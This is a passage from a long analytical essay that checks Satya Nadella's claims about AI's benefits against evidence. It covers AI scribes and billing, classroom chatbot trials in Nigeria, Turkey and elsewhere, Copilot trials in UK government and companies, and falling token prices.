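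Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers a longer period but provides weaker evidence about cause than its title suggests. At six large health systems that adopted scribes, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But scribes were not yet common for much of that period, the billing rules changed partway through, and the study had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Level 4 visits to physicians' offices also rose nationally, from 38.5 to 45 percent of the total between 2018 and 2023.

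By 2026, though, few people in the industry seemed to doubt that scribes increased billing. Trang (2026), writing for the health news site STAT, quoted Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers at a private meeting all agreed that scribes were raising the intensity of billing. Advisory Board (2026) relayed an account of a hospital executive who had called scribes "magic" for bringing joy back to medicine and now wanted "coding uplift" from them. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reported the Peterson institute's finding that one health system had gained $1,004 a month per provider, or about $12,000 a year, which is four times the UCSF estimate.

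The two sides, which both have money at stake, disagree about whether the higher codes are correct. Trilliant Health thinks doctors used to undercharge because their notes were thin or because they feared accusations of fraud. Insurers suspect that the new codes are inflated. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* cites an estimate by Blue Health Intelligence, an insurance data firm, that more aggressive coding with AI has added about $2.3 billion to health spending. A separate dispute concerns the AI coding tools that hospitals use. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that these tools had helped add $942 million to its members' costs over 2023–2025 without a matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group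 Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

Nadella's claim has a problem even if every higher code is correct. The insurer pays more for the same visit, the provider receives the difference, and the patient gets the same care. Insurers recover the money through premiums, which employers and workers share. Patients who have not met their deductible pay some of it directly, and taxpayers cover much of Medicare's part. A correct code can benefit everyone if it prevents a rejected claim or a payment dispute, which would cost both sides money. The UCSF researchers found no rise in rejected claims, but that is not evidence of a saving.

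The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer health plans to rise by 9 percent in 2027. It names providers' use of AI scribes and similar software as one of the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reported that insurers are already trying to recover the money from providers. Higher costs are an awkward result for a technology that is supposed to earn public permission, because many patients will notice a higher premium without ever knowing that a scribe helped their doctor.

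### Whether patients get healthier

Nadella also said the doctor would have more time for the patient. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore, with and without a scribe. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe and 5.3 without. Visit length did not change significantly, but patients got more of the clinician's attention, with eye contact rising from 69.6 to 77.1 percent of the visit. In interviews, patients in Wisconsin also described clinicians as more present and their explanations as clearer, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part.

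Some of the saved time goes to other patients, which helps people waiting for appointments. In the five-institution study, scribe users saw slightly more patients each week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. A commentary on the study warned that hospitals could waste the benefit if they used the time only to fit in more visits and not to improve care.

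None of these studies measures patients' health. The two NEJM AI trials set out to measure note time and clinicians' well-being, and the five-institution study did not assess clinical outcomes. UCLA researchers have since registered a further analysis of their trial, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, but a patient's experience of a visit is different from recovery. A scribe could plausibly improve health, since a doctor who is looking at the patient may notice more and a less exhausted doctor may stay in the job. An error in the record could just as plausibly do harm.

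Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) came closer by judging the care itself. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, they tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult uses a language model from OpenAI to check what the clinician enters during the visit, rather than to write the notes as a scribe does. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects, and the clinician still makes the decision.

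The researchers compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult, and had independent physicians look for errors in a sample. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI employees were among the authors. The physicians also judged written records, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Still, diagnostic errors affect patients' health much more directly than the time doctors spend typing.

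At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could be real or due to chance. A study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size (7.84 × (0.043 × 0.957 + 0.038 × 0.962) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 24,400), and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Penda study included fewer than 40,000 visits in total. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, which leaves little room for any tool to show an effect.

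To support Nadella's phrase "improving health outcomes", a trial would therefore have to be very large or focus on patients who are likely to do badly. A trial of scribes could randomly assign whole clinics to use them or not, then count patients with controlled blood pressure, missed follow-up tests or emergency admissions over a year or two. Microsoft's 30 million visits a quarter would supply more than enough patients. The studies so far give fairly good evidence that scribes make doctors' work less draining, and the Kenyan one gives some evidence that a different kind of tool prevents mistakes, but none shows that patients ended up healthier.

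## Education: chatbots in Nigerian and Turkish classrooms

Nadella's education test is easier to check than his health test, because researchers can give students an exam at the end of a trial. The results of two early trials seem to conflict. In Nigeria, pupils who studied English after school with Microsoft's Copilot learned more than pupils who went without. In Turkey, students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did better while they had it and worse once it was gone. Both trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers have since run many more trials.

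Tests have different scales, so these studies give their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, those 3 points move a student from the middle of the group, the 50th percentile, to about the 62nd.

Most things schools try have a smaller effect than that. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomized trials in education with a median effect of 0.10. In another review it cites, the average gain from structured tutoring by people was 0.29.

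### After school in Benin City

The World Bank ran its trial in June and July 2024 at nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the eligible pupils, typically aged 15, volunteered. A lottery gave 657 of the 1,328 volunteers a place. The other 671 had only their normal classes.

The program offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils sat in pairs at computers in the school lab, about 30 to a session, and used the free chatbot version of Copilot. Each session covered a topic from the national English curriculum. The teacher supplied an opening prompt instructing the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers, then walked around the room keeping pupils on task.

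Both groups then took a multiple-choice test on paper. Pupils with a place in the program scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move the middle pupil to about the 59th percentile. The study's headline figure of 0.31 also includes questions about AI and digital skills. The gain was 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, which covered more material than the program. This is reassuring because the researchers did not write that exam.

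De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain of 0.24 standard deviations with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations in English a year, which is the main reason the comparison is striking.

Only 64 percent of the lottery's winners and 50 percent of its losers took the final test, so the tested pupils in the two groups may no longer have been alike. The researchers recalculated the effect with a method that allows for such losses, and it stayed positive. Fewer people have noticed that one large school supplied a third of the pupils in the program. Without that school, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attributed the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't by itself halve it. The program may have worked much better in that school than in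 the others.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra teaching time. Lottery winners could get 18 more hours of English than losers, or about 13 at the average attendance of 72 percent. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with teachers explains the gain, since tutoring by people tends to do little unless it is one-on-one or in small groups. But the pupils also spent those hours reading and writing English, which would probably have helped them somewhat even with a textbook. Separating the two effects would require a third group that stayed after school with a teacher but no chatbot, and De Simone and colleagues leave such experiments to future research. The 0.24 is therefore the combined effect of Copilot and the rest of the extra English program.

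### Mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment at one large high school in the fall of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part, many from advantaged families. In the main sample, 77 percent had two parents with college degrees and 62 percent had a private tutor.

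Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot called GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with longer instructions. Teachers gave it the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints but never the full solution.

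In practice sessions, students using GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those using the textbook, and students using GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, Bastani and colleagues found that the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. That is about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move the middle student down to about the 42nd percentile. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group.

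When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the most common message from its users, it answered correctly only about half the time. They found no evidence that students did especially badly on exam problems matching the ones it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, as they should have if its mistakes had taught them the wrong method. Arithmetic slips, which students should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were copying. If they are right, the finding does not depend on how poor GPT-4 was at mathematics, because students can copy a correct answer just as easily.

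The study's main weakness is its short time span. Each exam came right after the practice, and four sessions at one school can't show whether students would learn to use a chatbot more sensibly over a year. Despite the work teachers put into GPT Tutor, students who used it learned no more than they would have from a textbook. By Nadella's standard, it used electricity without improving an education outcome.

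### Hints, answers and the teacher's part

Differences in how students used the chatbots help reconcile the results of the two trials. The Nigerian prompts, like those of GPT Tutor, steered the model toward explaining, and the harm in Turkey came from the chatbot that gave students the answers. Teachers also had different roles. Nigerian teachers had three days of training. While pupils talked freely with the chatbot, the teachers walked around to keep the conversations relevant and had follow-up questions to suggest if pupils needed help. In Turkey, the teacher and a staff member were present during practice to make sure students used no other websites or applications.

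This explains why one chatbot did harm, but not why the Nigerian pupils gained while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group. Different comparison groups probably explain some of that gap. Nigerian pupils who lost the lottery did no extra English, while the Turkish textbook group spent as much time on the same problems as the other students. This is another reason to suspect that extra time produced part of the Nigerian gain.

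Later experiments mostly support the distinction between hints and answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers steered a random group of students toward learning from an AI tool instead of just getting answers from it. Test scores improved in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice led University of Nottingham students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores. Telling students how to use a chatbot may help less than designing it to give hints instead of answers.

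In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied people who had help from AI and then worked alone. According to Contractor and Reyes, participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers. But participants chose what to ask for, and those who asked for hints may have been better students to begin with.

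### Trials reported in 2026

A trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra time by using AI in existing lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, in which Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students from 48 grade 7 and 8 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The others had standard lessons, and their teachers received the same training. Students worked in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, whose messages were mostly questions, with only 2 percent giving a direct solution.

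The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, almost the same as the English gain in Nigeria, without a longer school day. This makes it more believable that Copilot caused some of the gain in Benin City, although the subject, country and model were different. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Google was also testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. Similar trials are under way elsewhere, including one in India listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance. They should show whether the Sierra Leone result was typical.

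Stronger students benefited more. Google's estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, pupils with better earlier grades and from better-off homes gained more. Some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. At Davos, Fink had raised a similar worry that AI use was skewed toward educated people.

A trial by Contractor and Reyes complicates the warning from Turkey. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In half of the sessions they could use ordinary ChatGPT, and nothing stopped it from writing the whole essay. Students in those sessions still scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. A week later their lead was 0.21, just short of statistical significance.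 Some of the first result may reflect cheating, because students with AI broke the test's rules more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15, though nobody broke the rules in the second session.

So an unrestricted chatbot does not always do harm. Most of the Middlebury students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9 percent used it purely to do the work. Those few handed in highly rated essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Students in the experiment also knew that a test was coming and that good scores would be rewarded, which gave them a reason to learn the material that ordinary homework may not.

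Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on tests taken unaided. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Most of the trials were small or short, and their results ranged from the loss in Turkey to large gains in medical and dental training.

Two other studies suggest what makes AI teaching effective. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Python course for 1,047 high school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, but for some of them an algorithm chose the next practice problem to suit them. The gentic.news article *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* appears to give this trial's result in its title. Since both groups had the same chatbot, the gain came from better-chosen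 problems.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors on questions from the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Among 2,383 participants, the gains from the two kinds of tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, while a human tutor cost $4.81. A school would save far less than that, because people still have to write the lessons and run the sessions. The program in Nigeria cost about $48 per pupil even though Copilot was free.

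Better models alone may not improve learning much. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 is much better at reasoning. Both models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones, but it is consistent with the Turkish evidence that students' habits matter more than the chatbot's accuracy.

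### Homework with nobody watching

Almost all of these trials took place in a classroom or a laboratory, with an adult present and a set time for study, but most students use chatbots on their own. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. They compared changes in scores between students who took up AI and students who had not. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and time spent on homework fell by 30 percent, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent on high school entrance exams and 24 percent on college entrance exams, and those losses took about two years to appear in full.

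The study in China did not randomly assign students to use AI. Some may have turned to chatbots because they had lost interest in school, in which case their exam scores would have fallen anyway. The losses are also so large that they need confirming. Still, Strömberg and colleagues found them concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, as one would expect if they were copying. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. This fits the pattern in Turkey. A trial of six or eight weeks could not have detected a loss that takes two years to develop.

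Microsoft acknowledges in its own review of the research, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without guardrails. Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed studies of AI tutoring in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) and concluded that such tutoring can improve learning, depending on how it is structured and how engaged the students are. They found little evidence on whether students remember the material later or can apply it to new problems.

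### Use and learning

Contractor and Reyes cite figures from OpenAI and others showing that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, that people of college age send nearly half of the messages, and that over a quarter of those messages concern learning. AI would easily pass a test that counted student users, but Nadella asked for better education outcomes, and heavy use can go with worse ones. The Chinese students who appeared to rely on AI most for their homework lost the most on exams.

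The evidence on outcomes is better than it is for AI scribes, since several randomized trials have found that students learned more. The Nigerian trial used a Microsoft product. These gains came mostly from lessons that teachers or researchers had planned around the chatbot, which supports Nadella's claim that customers have to "do the hard work". No study has shown that AI raised results across a country's schools, and the largest study of everyday use found worse results.

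Students are also poor judges of whether AI is helping them. In Turkey, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. At Middlebury, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 4. So AI could keep the public's permission in education for a while without improving what students know. Parents see the homework marks first, and in China the full harm took two years to appear in entrance exam results.

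## Office work: Copilot in government and in companies

Nadella's remaining tests are public sector efficiency and private sector competitiveness. Microsoft's Copilot for office software is supposed to improve both. It works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams (Microsoft's meeting and chat program). It summarizes long email chains, drafts replies and documents, writes up meetings and searches an employee's files.

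Microsoft reports that employers were paying for more than 30 million Copilot seats by July 2026, and that the number of daily users rose more than fivefold in the year to October. These figures measure sales and use, not results. The UK government and Microsoft's own economists have both tried to find out what changes when people get Copilot.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

About 20,000 UK civil servants in 12 organizations had Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82 percent would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

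The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. Seventeen percent of users noticed no clear saving.

People often overestimate such savings, as doctors did in one pilot of AI scribes. There was also no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered the survey. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average saving would have been about 9 minutes (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000). That figure is surely too low, but people who liked Copilot were probably more willing to answer.

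The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved. A government statement on the UK Parliament website was less careful, calling the methodology "robust" and saying AI tools were "liberating civil servants from repetitive administrative tasks". Microsoft was also less careful, describing the result as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters". The trial offers some evidence that users spent less time on admin, but only their impressions support the claim that they spent more time on what matters.

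### A stricter count in one department

The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licenses, ran its own evaluation. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it found no evidence that the time savings had led to higher productivity.

The department asked license holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they wrote down how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators analyzed 300 diaries covering about 1,400 tasks. To calculate the time saved, they counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had thrown away what Copilot produced or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

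After these corrections, drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours, down from 1.5, but the saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to half an hour, and generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The second correction can understate Copilot's value, because an extra task can be worth doing. A civil servant who has Copilot summarize research that would otherwise have gone unread may make a better decision. But the correction does account for the extra work that an easy tool creates, which the larger survey missed.

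The evaluators then watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the people without it scored 5. Copilot users were slower and less accurate in Excel. Eleven people are too few to settle anything, but the time saved on the slides could be lost if somebody had to redo them.

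The department's usage records also suggest that a saving of 26 minutes a day is high, at least for its own staff. License holders averaged 72 actions in Copilot over 63 working days, or about 1.1 a day, so each action would have had to save 23 minutes to reach that figure. Using Copilot to draft a report might save that much, but the saving on an email was about 12 minutes, according to the diaries.

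The productivity finding is weaker than it sounds. The evaluators wrote that productivity gains were "not a key aim" of their work and that they had collected little data on them. They relied mostly on interviews, including a focus group of six colleagues who didn't have Copilot and hadn't noticed its users getting more done. A group that small could easily miss a real improvement.

The two evaluations conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that people thought they saved time on particular tasks, and neither measured how much work the government got done. Some of the department's staff said they used the time for strategy or policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but doesn't shorten anyone's wait for a decision.

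Measuring the minutes saved also misses some of Copilot's benefits. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with it than their colleagues, and one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability could look away in a meeting to take a sip of water without fear of losing track of the discussion. A government might reasonably pay for these benefits even if its output stayed the same.

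### Later trials and larger deployments

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and runs job centers, improved on both studies by also surveying people without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

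A comparison group helps, but the department gave out licenses first come, first served, often through managers or nominations by colleagues, so the people who got one may already have been quicker workers. The department also had no measurements from before the trial and relied on what people said about themselves. It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. It looks like an average across eight tasks, not a total for the day, because the estimates for single tasks include 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails.

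The trial covered only head-office staff, so it provided little evidence about how Copilot would work in job centers, the part of the department that most of the public deals with.

The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), allocated 3,000 licenses at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* summarizes the result as a saving of 2 to 3 percent of the working week, or about 60 minutes. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the government-wide figure of 26 minutes. HMRC corrected for uneven use of Copilot and for bias in who answered the survey, two of the main weaknesses of the government-wide figure, but participants still estimated their own savings. Among staff who did not use Copilot, 46 percent mentioned worries about security and privacy.

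HMRC then bought Copilot on a large scale. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported a plan for 32,000 licenses that year and 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year. That is 40 hours a year for each of 50,000 people, or slightly less than an hour a week, which is close to the cautious estimate. Staff had to complete a 90-minute training course before using the software, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*.

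By April 2026 the rollout was somewhat smaller than planned. Horton (2026), in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, reported that HMRC was also about to switch on Copilot's agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. HMRC's head of AI, James Mitton, wants HMRC to become "the most AI-enabled tax authority on the planet". He also said HMRC's AI work had already delivered £8 billion, but he credited the money to established tools, so the figure isn't evidence about Copilot.

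The National Health Service in England has a much bigger deployment. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, wrote that the rollout followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* gave October 2026 as the expected completion date and listed letters, staff rotas and discharge planning among the uses.

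If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the health service would gain the time of about 48,000 full-time workers (505,000 × 43 ÷ 450). A gain that large should be visible in waiting times, overtime bills or how soon patients go home. Discharge paperwork was one of Nadella's examples in June 2025. The health service could have tested for such a gain by giving Copilot to some hospitals a year before others and comparing how long patients who were fit to leave waited to be discharged.

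### What the saved time is worth

Saving 26 minutes on each of 220 working days comes to about 95 hours a year. If an hour of a civil servant's time costs an illustrative £20, those hours are worth about £1,900. Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month, or roughly £280 a year, though large customers may pay less. On those figures, the license costs about a seventh of the value of the time it saves.

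The £1,900 is the value of the time saved, but the government pays the same salary whether or not the person uses Copilot. It benefits only if the person does more or better work, or if it needs fewer staff. The last column of the table shows how much of the saved time must go into useful work to cover the cost of the license.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes saved a day | Hours a year | Value at £20 an hour | Share that must become output to cover £280 |
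|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trial, from Constantin | 43 | 158 | £3,150 | 9% |
| Government Digital Service | 26 | 95 | £1,910 | 15% |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 | 70 | £1,390 | 20% |
| HMRC trial, from Collab365 Spaces | 12 | 44 | £880 | 32% |

Even on HMRC's estimate, Copilot covers the cost of its license if people put a third of the time it saves, about four minutes a day, into useful work. That seems achievable, and it explains why a sensible manager might buy Copilot without proof. The real threshold is higher, because the calculation leaves out training, correcting mistakes and checking what Copilot writes.

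Because the threshold is low, sales are also a poor measure of how large the benefit is. A department should renew its licenses whether it gains five useful minutes a day from each employee or fifty. But Nadella's warning is about the public, and people outside the department might not notice a gain of five minutes a day.

### Less email and just as many meetings

The best study of Copilot in companies used software records instead of users' estimates. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Copilot for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long everyone spent on email, documents and meetings, but not what they wrote. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft.

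Workers with a Copilot license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without one, or about 16 minutes less per working day. This average includes the many people who seldom opened Copilot. For those who used it in more than half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of the 11.7 hours that workers had previously spent on email. They attributed the entire difference between the two groups to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

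The software measured email time in sessions, each lasting until 15 minutes had passed without the worker opening another email, so short gaps between emails probably counted as email time. A worker who began answering email in batches would appear to save time even if the reading and writing took as long as before. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reported a much smaller saving of half an hour a week on reading email. Fewer interruptions are still worth having, and regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. They also did less email outside working hours.

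Other parts of the job barely changed. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot most there. They finished some documents sooner, mainly those written with colleagues, but did not take the lead on more documents.

Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations. People may have responded to easier meetings by putting more work into them, which canceled out the time saved. The researchers prefer the second explanation, that workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need everyone's agreement to change a meeting. In support of this, people with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which they could do without anyone's agreement.

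This is close to Nadella's explanation at Davos that firms see little gain until they redesign their work. The experiment supports that explanation better than his anecdotes did, because the gains appeared where one person could act alone and not where a whole team had to change.

It didn't test the account directly, though, because nobody randomly assigned some firms to redesign their work. Dillon and colleagues did compare workers by how many of their close coworkers had Copilot, and found no clear difference in how meetings or responsibilities changed. But even in the half with more such coworkers, only 37 percent of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the comparison could have missed an effect that appears only when a whole team has it.

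The employer made a big difference to whether people used Copilot at all. At one firm, workers with a license used it in only 6 percent of weeks, and at another in 75 percent. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or previous work habits did. Training and management could explain this, as Nadella would expect, or the software may simply have been more useful at some firms than at others.

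These results also show that sales figures can overstate use. All 66 firms had volunteered to try a new product, yet in the last two months only about 37 percent of the workers with a license used it in a typical week. The government trial counted people as active if they had used Copilot once in 30 days. Microsoft's measure of daily use is stricter than either, and curiosity is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in a year. The rise also suggests that results from 2024, when the models were weaker and the software was unfamiliar, may understate what Copilot does now. But someone who uses it every day to shorten emails counts as a daily user even if the employer gets no more work done.

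### What executives report

If saved time were turning into more output on a large scale, companies should be selling more per employee. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether this had happened. The survey, which ran between November 2025 and January 2026, covered AI of every kind, from chatbots to robots, so its results don't measure the effect of Copilot alone.

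Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. The researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, which gave an average productivity gain from AI of 0.29 percent over the three years.

The sample is unusually good. Central banks ran most of the surveys and checked who was answering, and the same panels have predicted their firms' sales and hiring well in the past. But sales per employee go up and down for many reasons, and an executive could easily overlook a gain of 1 percent. If a fifth of a firm's staff saved 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their time, and used all of it for extra work that the firm could sell, productivity would rise by little more than 1 percent. Many executives would probably answer "no impact" despite the gain.

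The same executives expect AI to add 1.4 percent to productivity over the next three years, or 2.3 percent in the United States. Their forecasting record gives this some weight, although it comes from predicting ordinary changes a year ahead, not the effects of a new technology. Economists disagree far more. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add at most 0.66 percent to American productivity over ten years, and another that it will add 1.5 percentage points every year. The low estimate is for the productivity of labor and capital together and the high one is for labor alone, but that explains only a little of the gap.

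Critics of AI often prefer to cite the claim, quoted against Nadella in January, that 95 percent of organizations get no return from AI. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report based on interviews with people at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. This is weak evidence for a claim about organizations in general.

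The figure is also narrower than most people who quote it think, because it covers only AI tools built for a particular business task. According to the report, 60 percent of organizations had looked at such tools, 20 percent had tried one in a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use successfully. The 95 percent therefore includes many organizations that never ran a pilot. About one in four of the organizations that ran one succeeded. Nearly 40 percent of organizations reported deploying a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, though the report found that these assistants mostly helped individuals rather than profits. *Firm Data on AI* supports a similar but milder conclusion with much better evidence, so there is little reason to keep quoting the 95 percent.

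More recent evidence is much the same. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) called the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centers had raised the country's GDP by about 0.3 percent so far. That growth comes from supplying AI, and Nadella would see it as a sign of a bubble if it were the only growth AI produced.

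None of this evidence directly measures competitiveness, which was Nadella's test. But an economy-wide gain of 0.29 percent over three years would be hard for shoppers to notice in prices or products, whichever firms are ahead.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Nadella's case that the benefits will grow rests partly on his claim that token prices halve about every three months, which would cut them to a sixteenth in a year.

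Independent figures support a fall of roughly that speed for a fixed level of quality. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, halving about every 2.8 months. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slow end of that range, the price halves every four months, and at the fast end, every five weeks. Both sets of figures predate Davos, so they can't show whether prices have kept falling at that rate.

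A customer who always wants the newest model may see no such fall in price. Anthropic charged the same price per token for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 as it had 14 months earlier for Claude 3 Opus, a less capable model.

Bills also depend on how many tokens people use. Say a company buys a billion tokens a year at $10 per million and pays $10,000. A year later the price has fallen to a sixteenth of that, or 62.5 cents per million, but the company uses 20 billion tokens. It pays $12,500, a quarter more. Usage could plausibly grow that much if a company moves from chatbots to agents. A chatbot answers a question once, while an agent may read dozens of files, try something, check the result and start again, using tokens at every step.

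With a Copilot seat, by contrast, the employer pays a fixed monthly fee. If tokens get cheaper, Microsoft keeps the saving unless it lowers the fee or adds features. If employees use many more tokens, Microsoft bears the extra cost, so it has a strong reason not to run an expensive model when a cheap one would do.

### Cost per outcome

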